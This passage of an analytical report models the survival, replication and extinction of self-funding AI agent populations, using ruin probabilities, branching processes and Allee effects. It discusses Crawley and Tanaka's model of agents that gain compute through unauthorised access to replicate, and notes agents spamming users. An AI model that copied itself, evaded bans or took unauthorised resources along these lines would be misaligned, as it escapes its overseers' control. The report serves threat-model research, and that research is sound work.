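| $5 | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| $20 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An agent that only breaks even on average eventually goes broke, because random swings in its balance will at some point take it to zero. Breaking even is therefore too weak a test of whether an agent can support itself. An agent with a $5 surplus faces most of its risk in the first hundred days, and if it survives them it has usually saved enough to be fairly safe. The formula gives this agent a 30% chance of going broke, but it treats income as a smooth flow with random noise, which only roughly describes occasional $125 jobs. A day-by-day calculation for those jobs gives a 25% chance.

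Job size matters as much as the surplus. If the agent earned the same $25 a day from $50 jobs, with an even chance of finding one each day, σ would fall to $25 and the chance of going broke would fall from 30% to 1%. Large freelance projects cover an agent's costs most easily, but they are also the most likely to bankrupt it. The agent described earlier, which makes a $150 attempt at an average Upwork project every seven and a half days, has a surplus of about $6 a day and a σ of about $86. With a $300 wallet, it has roughly a 60% chance of going broke.

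Qu and colleagues say that an agent should keep reserves against bad luck but do not say how much. By the formula, an agent with a σ of $50 needs about $190 to keep its chance of going broke at 5% if its surplus is $20 a day, $750 if it is $5, and $3,700 if it is $1. Halving the surplus doubles the reserve needed and, if most of the start-up cost is reserve, cuts the rate of new starts to a quarter. A population of agents that each have a $5 surplus and began with $750 would start new agents at 0.67% a day, too slowly to replace the 1% that stop each day.

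### Spending the surplus on copies

These probabilities apply to an agent that never spends its surplus. Bruno de Finetti objected to the same assumption in insurance because it lets a profitable company's reserve grow without limit. *On the Optimal Dividend Problem for Insurance Risk Models with Surplus-Dependent Premiums* (2016) describes his alternative, in which the company pays out everything above a set level. A company that follows this rule always goes broke eventually, because its reserve never grows large enough to cover every losing run.

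An agent that spends its surplus on copies follows the same rule. Suppose it starts with $300 and moves anything above that into a fund for copies. With a daily surplus of $5 and a σ of $50, it goes broke after 56 days on average. By then the fund has received an average of $580 (the original $300 plus 56 days of surplus), enough for 1.9 copies at $300 each. The lineage grows even though every agent in it goes broke, because each one leaves almost two successors on average.

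An agent that let its wallet grow to $600 before paying for copies would last about 325 days and leave 6.4 copies, but the copies would start later and the lineage would grow more slowly. *Optimal ratcheting of dividends in a Brownian risk model* (2020) describes the same trade-off for companies, which can pay shareholders early or keep money to survive bad times.

The calculation is sensitive to set-up costs. It assumes that all $300 goes into the new agent's wallet. If $100 of that pays for accounts and other set-up, the wallet starts at $200, and an agent lasts only 21 days and leaves 1.02 copies. The lineage then barely replaces itself, even though its agents have a 20% margin. A small additional risk of bans would make it shrink.

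### The chance that a lineage dies out

Even a growing lineage can die out if its first few agents stop before they make copies. Suppose each agent starts copies at an average rate of λ per day and stops at a rate of μ, and let q be the chance that one agent's lineage eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either that the agent stops, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or that it starts a copy. After a copy there are two agents, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has probability q². So

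q = (μ + λq²)/(λ + μ)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the probability that a single founder's lineage dies out. A population with n founders goes extinct only if all n lineages die out, which has probability (μ/λ)ⁿ. The illustrative agents have a λ of 1.67% and a μ of 1%, so the probability of extinction is 60% with one founder and 0.6% with ten. The next table keeps losses at 1% a day and varies the surplus.

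| Daily surplus | New starts per day | One founder | Ten founders | Founders needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.30 | 1.1% | 91% | 39% | 49 |
| $3.60 | 1.2% | 83% | 16% | 26 |
| $5 | 1.67% | 60% | 0.6% | 10 |
| $20 | 6.67% | 15% | close to zero | 3 |

Separate wallets make extinction much more likely. Under the formula, an agent can start its first copy at any time, but an agent saving alone needs 60 days to fund one, and at a loss rate of 1% a day it has only a 55% chance of lasting that long. This raises the chance that one founder's lineage dies out from 60% to 82%. For ten founders that each save alone, the chance that all their lineages die out rises from 0.6% to 14%. If the ten pooled their surplus, they could start a copy every six days.

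A sponsor can overcome this kind of bad luck cheaply by trying again. If 60% of single-founder lineages die out, it takes 2.5 attempts on average to start one that lasts, at a cost of $750. With a $3.30 surplus it takes 11 attempts, or $3,300. Extra founders can't prevent extinction if agents stop faster than they start copies. *Ecology of AI Agents* shows that when agents work independently, starts and losses both grow in proportion to the population, though cooperation between agents can change that.

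### How long a small population lasts

A lineage that survives its early days grows until it fills its market, but chance can still end it. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, credits the mathematician William Feller with showing that a population that only holds steady is certain to die out eventually, so the important question is how long that takes. An article in the Encyclopedia of Theoretical Ecology explains that even when every animal has the same chance of dying or giving birth, the timing of births and deaths varies, so the population fluctuates. In a large population these variations mostly cancel out.

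The next table gives the average time until the last agent stops, starting from a full market. In this model, agents start copies at the full rate until they reach the ceiling, 1% stop each day, and chance affects each agent independently.

| Ceiling | $5 surplus | $3.30 surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 agents | 20 years | 3.5 years |
| 20 agents | 1,500 years | 9.6 years |
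| 50 agents | over a billion years | 90 years |

A small population with a comfortable margin can therefore survive runs of bad luck, but one with a thin margin needs several times as many agents to last as long. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) shows that a growing population's average time to extinction rises almost exponentially with its ceiling when accidents strike individuals separately. Something else would end the population before the billion years in the table had passed.

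Population counts can also hide a decline. Tremblay points out that plants or animals that can no longer reproduce may look numerous long after their population is bound to die out. Agents with a $2 surplus would look healthy in the same way. All of them make a profit, but they start copies at 0.67% a day and stop at 1%, so their number halves every 208 days. To an observer who counted them once a month, the slow decline would look like an ordinary bad season.

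### Shocks that hit every agent at once

Agents are less independent than animals because they may rent the same model, use the same payment service and sell on the same website. After the attack on Bankr, for example, the company froze every customer's transfers at once. A price rise or a change in a freelance site's rules can affect every agent on the same day, and its effect doesn't average out in a larger population.

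Suppose a population grows by half in a good month and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Average monthly growth is 5%, but one good month and one bad month turn 1,000 agents into 900. Lande estimates the long-run growth rate, which is the rate that matters for survival, as the average growth rate minus half its variance. Here that is 5% minus about 10%, so the population shrinks by about 5% a month.

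The next table applies Lande's formula to this population and to one that grows by 20% in an average month, with the same spread between good and bad months. The illustrative agents grow at close to that rate after losses.

| Ceiling | Average growth 5% a month | Average growth 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 4.6 years | 72 years |
| 1,000 agents | 8 years | 720 years |
| 100,000 agents | 15 years | 65,000 years |

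When long-run growth is positive, the average time to extinction rises as a power of the ceiling, roughly in proportion to it in this example. When long-run growth is negative, a thousandfold increase in the ceiling only about triples the time. A large market therefore offers little protection to agents with thin margins and large shared shocks.

Lande showed that modest populations can last a long time in a changing environment if their long-run growth is clearly positive. He wrote partly to correct earlier biologists, who had concluded that only enormous populations could survive. The risk of extinction over short periods can still be high. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* modelled a desert plant whose numbers grow by about 9% a year on average. The plant still had a 47% chance of falling below 200 individuals, the model's threshold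 for extinction, within 50 years, because a run of bad years could keep it from replenishing its seeds.

Rare disasters have a similar effect. If a wave of bans removes 90% of all agents, the illustrative population, which grows by 0.67% a day after losses, needs 345 days to recover. It can grow in the long run only if such waves come less often than about once a year. A population with a $3.30 surplus grows by 0.1% a day and needs more than six years between waves to grow in the long run. Lande treats catastrophes separately from ordinary good and bad periods, but Tremblay considers them the extreme of the same range and notes that measured variability keeps rising as records get longer. The records of AI agents cover only months, so they probably understate the worst shocks.

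A sudden loss also does more harm than a gradual one of the same size. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares the two for human populations, partly with Lande's growth model. If an illustrative population of 1,000 agents lost 300 in one day and then grew by 0.67% a day, it would have about 5,200 agents after 300 days. If it grew at the same rate but lost one agent a day instead, it would have about 6,400, because the agents that stopped later would have had time to pay for copies.

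### Failures shared by one model's instances

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply this reasoning directly to AI systems. Instances of one model share its weights and often its infrastructure, so one fault can stop all of them. Lo and Zhao divide time into generations of several months to a year, each a cycle of training and deployment. In a normal generation, each instance leaves m instances for the next. In a generation with a shock, which happens with probability p, it leaves h without human help. A lineage that gets no help grows in the long run only if

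p log h + (1 − p) log m > 0

In one simulation, a lineage grows by 50% in a normal generation (m = 1.5) and suffers a shock every 20 generations on average (p = 0.05). If each shock leaves half as many instances (h = 0.5), the lineage grows by about 42% per generation on average. If only three in 10,000 remain, it shrinks by about 2%. A lineage that grows this fast between shocks can survive very severe ones, as long as some instances remain. If h is zero and nobody restores the lineage, the first shock ends it.

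A slower-growing lineage can withstand much smaller losses. With m = 1.1, at least 16% of its instances must survive each shock, and with m = 1.05, at least 40% must. If a shock could wipe out an unprotected lineage, that lineage would have about an even chance of lasting 14 generations, whatever its size.

Lo and Zhao expect people to restore many systems after a failure. In their model, people are more likely to restore instances that use part of their resources to provide a useful service. Natural selection can favour providing the service, even though it slows growth in normal times, because it insures against failure. If shocks come once in 50 generations and the service takes 10% of an instance's resources, at most 20% of instances provide it. None do once the lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people could provide. The model is theoretical, with no measurements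 of how often real lineages fail or how people choose which ones to restore.

A lineage can also protect itself by saving. In that model, a lineage that gets no human help grows fastest if the share of its resources it sets aside for its own recovery equals the chance of a shock in each generation, which is 5% when a shock comes every 20 generations. Savings help only if they survive the shock, so money in a frozen wallet would not help.

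Using several models also protects a population. The population that grows by half in good months and shrinks by 40% in bad ones declines by about 5% a month in the long run. If its agents were split equally between two models with independent good and bad months, and a shared wallet evened up the two groups each month, that decline would shrink to almost nothing. With three models, the population would grow by 1.6% a month. The shared wallet matters because it lets groups that had a good month replace agents lost by groups that had a bad one.

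### Growing past the ceiling

The models so far assume that a population responds to a full market at once. A real population responds late. A new agent may spend two weeks looking for its first customer, and by then the market may be full. An agent that starts losing $5 a day can continue for 60 days on a $300 reserve, which keeps the market crowded. One way to include a delay of τ days is to make growth depend on how full the market was τ days ago:

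dN/dt = gN(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/N*)

If g times τ is small, the population approaches the ceiling N* smoothly. If it is larger, the population passes the ceiling, falls below it, and rises again. When g times τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, small swings around the ceiling grow and the oscillation becomes permanent. At exactly π/2, small swings neither grow nor fade, and each takes 2π/g days, which is four times the delay τ.

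| Population | Growth per day (g) | Delay that sustains cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that buy $30,000 GPUs | 0.2% | 785 days |
| Illustrative agents with 1% losses | 0.67% | 236 days |
| Agents with a $20 surplus and 1% losses | 5.67% | 28 days |
| Copies that all earned as much as Earendel | 35% | 4.5 days |

Slower-growing populations are therefore more stable. With a 60-day delay, a population of illustrative agents that grew freely up to its ceiling would overshoot it by about 7% and then settle. Even GPU buyers who wait a year for delivery would overshoot by about 24% and then return to the ceiling. Agents with a $20 surplus and the same 60-day delay would reach 11 times the ceiling and then go extinct, as their population fell to far less than one agent.

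An elevenfold overshoot could not happen on earnings alone. The average agent would earn about $2 a day, lose $18 and run out of money in 17 days, and no agent would have a surplus to pay for copies. Sponsors or token buyers could push a population much further past its ceiling than earnings could, because their money doesn't depend on what the agents earn. With a 14-day delay, a population of agents with a $20 surplus would pass its ceiling by 28% and then settle. Larger swings are dangerous because each low point leaves a small population whose survival depends on luck.

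### Populations that live on sponsors

A population can last without making any profit if sponsors keep adding agents. Suppose sponsors start 1,000 agents a week and 5% of all running agents stop each week. The population settles at 20,000, where 5% is 1,000 agents. Starting from zero, it reaches 90% of that level in about 45 weeks. If the sponsors stopped adding agents, half the agents would be gone in about 14 weeks.

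The sponsors would have to pay for the running agents' losses as well as for new agents. At $300 each, 1,000 new agents a week would cost $15.6 million a year. If each of the 20,000 running agents lost $5 a day, covering their losses would cost another $36.5 million a year. If each lost about 18 cents a day, roughly what the average iLands agent lost, that second cost would be $1.3 million a year.

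Agents that earn something multiply the sponsors' effect. If sponsors start I agents a day and agents start copies at a rate λ that is below the loss rate μ, the population settles at

N = I/(μ − λ)

If 1% of agents are lost each day and sponsors add one agent a day, the population settles at 100 when agents earn no surplus. It settles at 150 when each agent has a surplus of $1 a day, and at 3,000 when each has $2.90, just under the $3 needed for the population to replace itself. The population of 3,000 would look almost independent of its sponsors. If they left, it would take nearly six years to halve, compared with 69 days for a population whose agents earned no surplus.

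Sponsors also remove the risk of permanent extinction. If somebody started one agent a month and 5% of those running stopped each week, an average of 4.6 agents would be running. About 1% of the time there would be none, until somebody started the next one.

The multi-agent system in *Economy of Minds* (2026) has a similar supply of new agents. Agents that help complete tasks build up wealth, and the system makes altered copies of the wealthy ones. It removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and adds new ones until the population reaches a set maximum. The size of that population is not evidence of whether its agents could pay for themselves, because the system adds new ones regardless of what the old ones earned.

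On *build or die*, a small commercial service, agents run on a limited supply of money. Its maker wrote on Product Hunt that users had launched more than 20 agents and that 13 were dead. Each user received at least $5 in free credit, and one agent that spent $11 a day lasted less than a week. The service's website lists five agents that stopped between 7 and 11 May 2026, all with the cause "budget exhausted". One of them had run 950 cycles without any callers. These agents had almost no income, so they would have gone broke even without bad luck.

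Long records of individual agents would let researchers separate earnings from sponsorship. According to *iLands launches*, a press release from PawLogic, the company behind iLands, every agent there leaves a record of what it owned and how its choices turned out. If those records include every top-up, PawLogic could measure how long agents last on their own income.

### The conditions for each outcome

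The table below assumes a start-up cost of $300, losses of 1% a day and full reinvestment. In an uncrowded market, the critical surplus, μK/s, is $3 a day. It rises to $6 if a developer keeps half of the surplus.

| Conditions | What happens without a sponsor |
|---|---|
| Surplus of zero or less | Agents stop as their reserves run out |
| Surplus between $0 and $3 | Each agent can make a profit, but the population shrinks to nothing |
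| Surplus slightly above $3, with small shared shocks | A small population can last for years, and for much longer if its market has room for 50 agents |
| Surplus above $3, with shared shocks that make long-run growth negative | The population may grow at times but eventually disappears, even in a large market |
| Surplus well above $3, with growth times delay below 1.57 | The population settles near its ceiling |
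| Surplus well above $3, with growth times delay above 1.57 | The population repeatedly grows too large and crashes, and a crash can end it |

If a sponsor adds agents at a steady rate, a population that would otherwise shrink settles at the number of agents added each day divided by the net daily loss rate.

A thin margin leaves a small stable population only within a narrow range. In the example at the start of this section, the population would be below 100 only if the first agent's surplus were between $3 and $3.50 a day, and a 2.5% rise in running cost would eliminate it. Small populations are more likely to come from small markets with good margins. If a niche pays each agent $25 a day until ten agents fill it, the population lasts about 20 years on average before bad luck ends it, provided no shared shock does so first. With the same ten places and a $3.30 surplus, it lasts three and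 a half years.

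## Is there a minimum size below which a population shrinks?

In the formulas so far, the only advantage of a larger population is that it survives bad luck more easily. If agents cooperate or share a cost, however, a small population may shrink while a larger population of identical agents grows. The size that separates these two outcomes is the critical population size.

### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this kind of benefit an Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague reported that goldfish in water containing silver lived longer in a group than alone. An Allee effect is strong if a population below some critical size shrinks, and weak if a small population only grows more slowly than a larger one.

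African wild dogs, for example, hunt together and usually raise the pups of a single pair, and a pack that is too small can't reliably spare an adult to guard the pups. Angulo, Rasmussen and colleagues (2013), in *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?*, followed 20 packs in Zimbabwe. Litters had about 0.4 more pups for each extra dog in the pack, and the number of surviving pups per dog peaked in packs of around ten.

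Sixteen of the 20 packs died out during the study, but the total number of dogs in the area had no clear effect on litters or pup survival. The minimum size applied to each pack, and large packs could make up for the loss of small ones. For agents too, the relevant size is that of the group that shares the benefit, which may be much smaller than the whole population.

A population whose members do better in larger numbers may still have no critical size, because crowding can cancel the benefit. *The Evidence for Allee Effects* (Kramer, Dennis and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 91 studies and found conclusive evidence of Allee effects in 59 animal species, but no good evidence of a critical density for most populations. More than half of the studies didn't distinguish a benefit to one part of an animal's life, such as its survival, from a benefit to population growth.

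### Crawley and Tanaka's model

*Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, applies the idea to AI. Their agents don't earn money. They gain computing power through unauthorised access and use it to run more agents. If each agent works alone, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ is the length of one round of attempts, q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, and κ is the average number of agents that a success adds. The loss rate μ is the share of agents that stop in one round, rather than in one day as elsewhere. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ, regardless of how many agents there are. For example, if each success adds one agent and 20% of agents stop each round, the success rate must be above 20% for the population to grow.

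If all the agents work on one attempt together, the chance of success depends on the size of the group, and a success lets every member add κ agents:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is its success rate. The collaboration gain, β, measures how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka derive this curve by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that each extra step the group looks ahead solves a constant fraction of the remaining cases. Each extra step also multiplies the number of paths to check, so doubling the group doubles the paths it can check but takes it only a little deeper into the tree.

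The population holds steady when p(N) equals μ/κ, which they call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group then cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so reaching 20% takes almost five doublings, or about 463 agents. The next table shows the growth per round if a success lets each member add one agent.

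| Agents | Chance of success | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A developer who tested 16 of these agents would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the model was safe at any scale.

Small errors in the inputs change the threshold a lot. If the group of 16 succeeded 12% of the time, the threshold would be about 244 agents. If the population needed a success rate of 25% to hold steady, the threshold would be about 2,900.

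Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold. They know of little public data on how success changes with group size. They checked their curve against OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a software security test, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model used. With their other inputs unchanged, those values would put the threshold between 88 and 1,780 agents.

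Each fit rests on three data points, and the researchers warn against extending it to larger groups. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published security results stop at 16. They want AI companies to enlarge groups gradually in controlled settings and measure the success rate at each size. The tests also don't measure whether agents can add more agents.

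### A shared cost for agents that earn their money

Crawley and Tanaka's model does not carry over directly to agents that sell their work. In the model, one success benefits every member of the group, but a client pays once for a job no matter how many agents worked on it. In their example, the group must become 29 times larger to double its chance of success. If success brought a fixed payment, that growth would cut each agent's expected share by 93%, and small groups would do better than large ones.

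Crawley and Tanaka don't consider earned income, but a shared cost would give earning agents a critical size too. Suppose a group pays $200 a day for something all its members use, such as a registered company and a person to run it. That comes to $73,000 a year. If F is this shared overhead, each agent pays F/N, and the growth formula becomes

g = s(r − c − F/N)/K − μ

If each agent has a surplus of $5 a day, 40 agents just cover the $200 daily overhead. At a loss rate of 1%, replacing agents that stop costs another $3 per agent per day. That leaves $2 per agent for overhead, so the population needs 100 agents to hold steady.

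| Agents | Overhead per agent | Surplus after overhead | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.00 | −$5.00 | shrinks as reserves run out |
| 40 | $5.00 | $0 | −1.00% |
| 50 | $4.00 | $1.00 | −0.67% |
| 100 | $2.00 | $3.00 | 0% |
| 200 | $1.00 | $4.00 | +0.33% |
| 1,000 | $0.20 | $4.80 | +0.60% |

With full reinvestment, the critical size is F/(r − c − μK), which rises steeply as margins thin. If each agent earns a surplus (r − c) of $20 a day, the population needs 12 agents to avoid shrinking. At $3.30 a day, it needs 667. If a developer takes half of the surplus, each agent must earn a surplus of $6 a day to cover replacement, and the illustrative agents can't hold steady at any size.

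A sponsor could pay to get a population past the threshold. Starting 150 agents at once would cost $45,000, and the population would grow by 0.22% a day. Starting ten agents for $3,000 and paying their overhead until there were 100 would take 345 days and cost another $69,000. The larger start is cheaper, as long as there are enough customers for 150 agents from the beginning.

Agents that rent everything by the hour or by the token, and hold their own wallets, have almost no shared overhead. Conway Research's automatons come close to this design. If the overhead were $1 a day, a single illustrative agent could pay it and have a surplus of $4. The population would grow from one agent, but at half the speed it would reach later, which is a weak Allee effect. *Pushed beyond the brink* shows that random good and bad periods can turn a weak effect into a strong one, because they reduce long-run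 growth, which is already slowest in the smallest populations.

### When the minimum meets the ceiling

As a population gets larger, its growth rate rises and then falls, because sharing a cost helps small populations most and competition for customers hurts large ones most. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* describes the same pattern in animal populations. By one measure in *Reproduction and production in a social context*, the meat each wild dog gets from a chase peaks in packs of 12 and falls in larger ones.

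A hump-shaped curve of growth rate against population size can cross zero twice. The lower crossing is the critical size, and the upper one is the size at which the population settles. A population that starts slightly above the critical size grows towards the upper size, and one that starts slightly below it shrinks until it disappears.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the first agent earns $25 a day and each additional agent lowers every agent's daily revenue by half a cent. The next table adds a shared cost.

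| Shared overhead per day | Critical size | Size at which the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | 400 |
| $50 | 27 | 373 |
| $100 | 59 | 341 |
| $150 | 100 | 300 |
| $200 | 200 | 200 |
| more than $200 | none | no population lasts |

At $200, the two sizes meet. A population of exactly 200 could hold steady only if nothing ever disturbed it, since the loss of a single agent would start a decline. In general, no population can last if

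F > h²/(4d)

where d is the amount each additional agent takes off everyone's daily revenue, and h is what an agent in an empty market has left after running costs and replacements. Here h is $2 and d is half a cent, which gives $200.

A population with room to grow can still be fragile. With an overhead of $150, the growth rate never exceeds 0.09% a day, and the population needs almost five years to grow from 110 agents to 290. If running costs rose by 2%, it could not hold steady at any size.

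The result depends on how the market fills. If each agent keeps earning $25 a day until the agents have captured all the available revenue, the critical size with a $200 daily overhead stays at 100. The ceiling becomes (M − F)/(c + μK), which equals the critical size when capturable revenue is $2,500 a day, or about $910,000 a year. At the low estimate for lawful online work, $2.3 million a year, a population of 100 to 265 agents could last. In a market worth $100 million a year, the overhead lowers the ceiling by only about nine agents out of 11,900.

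### Do larger groups succeed more often?

The best evidence that larger groups of agents do better comes from software. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch. On average, programs built by one agent passed 19.3% of the tests, while those built by 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. On one of the programs, a group of 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, compared with 33.9% for a single agent.

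These results fit Crawley and Tanaka's curve with a β of about 0.026 for the five-program average and 0.056 for the single program. A group of 128 agents uses up to 128 times as much agent time as one agent, but its program passes only about one and a half times as many tests. Unless a client would pay far more for the better program, 128 self-funding agents would earn more by working on separate jobs.

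*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, using similar computing budgets for each system. Compared with a single agent, groups of agents ranged from 81% better on financial analysis, which they could split into separate parts, to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. The average difference was −0.3%. Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

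By that rule, freelance projects might still suit groups, since Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, where an agent has to talk to the person it is helping, and found that groups scored an average of 28 points lower than single agents. Groups did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic checks.

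Without a token limit, the groups at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. At that rate, an agent that spends $10 of its $20 running cost on the model would spend $55 on it, more than twice what it earns. One weakness of the test is that the agent planning the group's work couldn't see the full descriptions of its tools, and the group exactly followed only about a quarter of its orders to change a database. Yang and Shi prepared a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it.

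The loss from working together may shrink as models improve. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a model, each given half of the information, with one copy that had all of it, on puzzles that one copy could usually solve alone. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their success in pairs, and stronger models lost less. Instructions to ask the partner for missing facts and to recheck its answer recovered a substantial part of the loss.

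### Do losses stay constant as a group grows?

Crawley and Tanaka assume that an agent's chance of stopping doesn't depend on the size of the population, but they note that larger populations may be easier to detect. If the illustrative agents' loss rate started at 1% a day and rose by 0.1 percentage points for every hundred agents, a population with a shared overhead of $200 could last only at sizes between about 123 and 544 agents, however large its market. If the loss rate rose by more than 0.17 points for every hundred agents, no population could last.

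Nobody has measured this relationship for agents, but the press coverage of iLands' spam gives a hint of it, because a group of only a few agents might not have attracted that coverage. If an email company responded by blocking iLands' messages, it would also affect the agents that behaved well.

Losses could also fall as a group grows, because members can cover one another's shortfalls in bad weeks. In the earlier example, one agent with a $300 wallet had a 30% chance of eventually going broke. That chance falls to 9% if two such agents pool their wallets and to under 3% if three do. This Allee effect needs no shared overhead or joint work, but it protects only against bad luck that affects agents separately, so a ban that closes the shared account would still stop all of them.

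### Do coordination costs cancel the gain?

Agents that work together have to exchange messages, and the cost can grow with the size of the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini increased the number of completed tasks by 82%, so each agent completed about 9% fewer. The larger group also sent about a third more messages per task. With the stronger o3, doubling the number of agents more than doubled the number of completed tasks, but the results varied widely between runs.

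Coordinating a larger group can also take few extra tokens. In one series of tests in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of 64 agents used only 12% more tokens per task than groups of eight. But quality hardly changed between eight agents and 256, and at 256 about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing. An idle agent costs its group little if it pays by the token, but it still costs the full rent if it rents a machine by the day.

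Crawley and Tanaka repeat their example with three kinds of coordination problem:

| Coordination problem | Sizes at which the population grows | Smallest β that allows growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 463 | any above zero |
| Agents duplicate some of one another's work | above 1,714 | any above zero |
| A bottleneck caps the group's useful work | above 550 | 0.0259 |
| Congestion reduces useful work beyond 1,500 agents | 761 to 2,610 | 0.0332 |

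Their example has a β of 0.035, which barely allows growth under congestion. The average from Zhan and colleagues, about 0.026, would rule out such growth.

The same problem can limit a group that earns its money. Suppose each illustrative agent spends a tenth of a cent a day on messages for every other agent in its group. With the $200 overhead, the group can survive only with between about 106 and 1,900 agents, even in an unlimited market. But Crawley and Tanaka note that congestion matters only if a group can't leave some agents idle or divide into independent groups. Earning agents could divide, and once a group passed 632 agents, splitting it in half would reduce total costs, even though each half would have its own $200 overhead. Each half would start with 316 agents, about three times the minimum, and could grow until it was worth dividing again.
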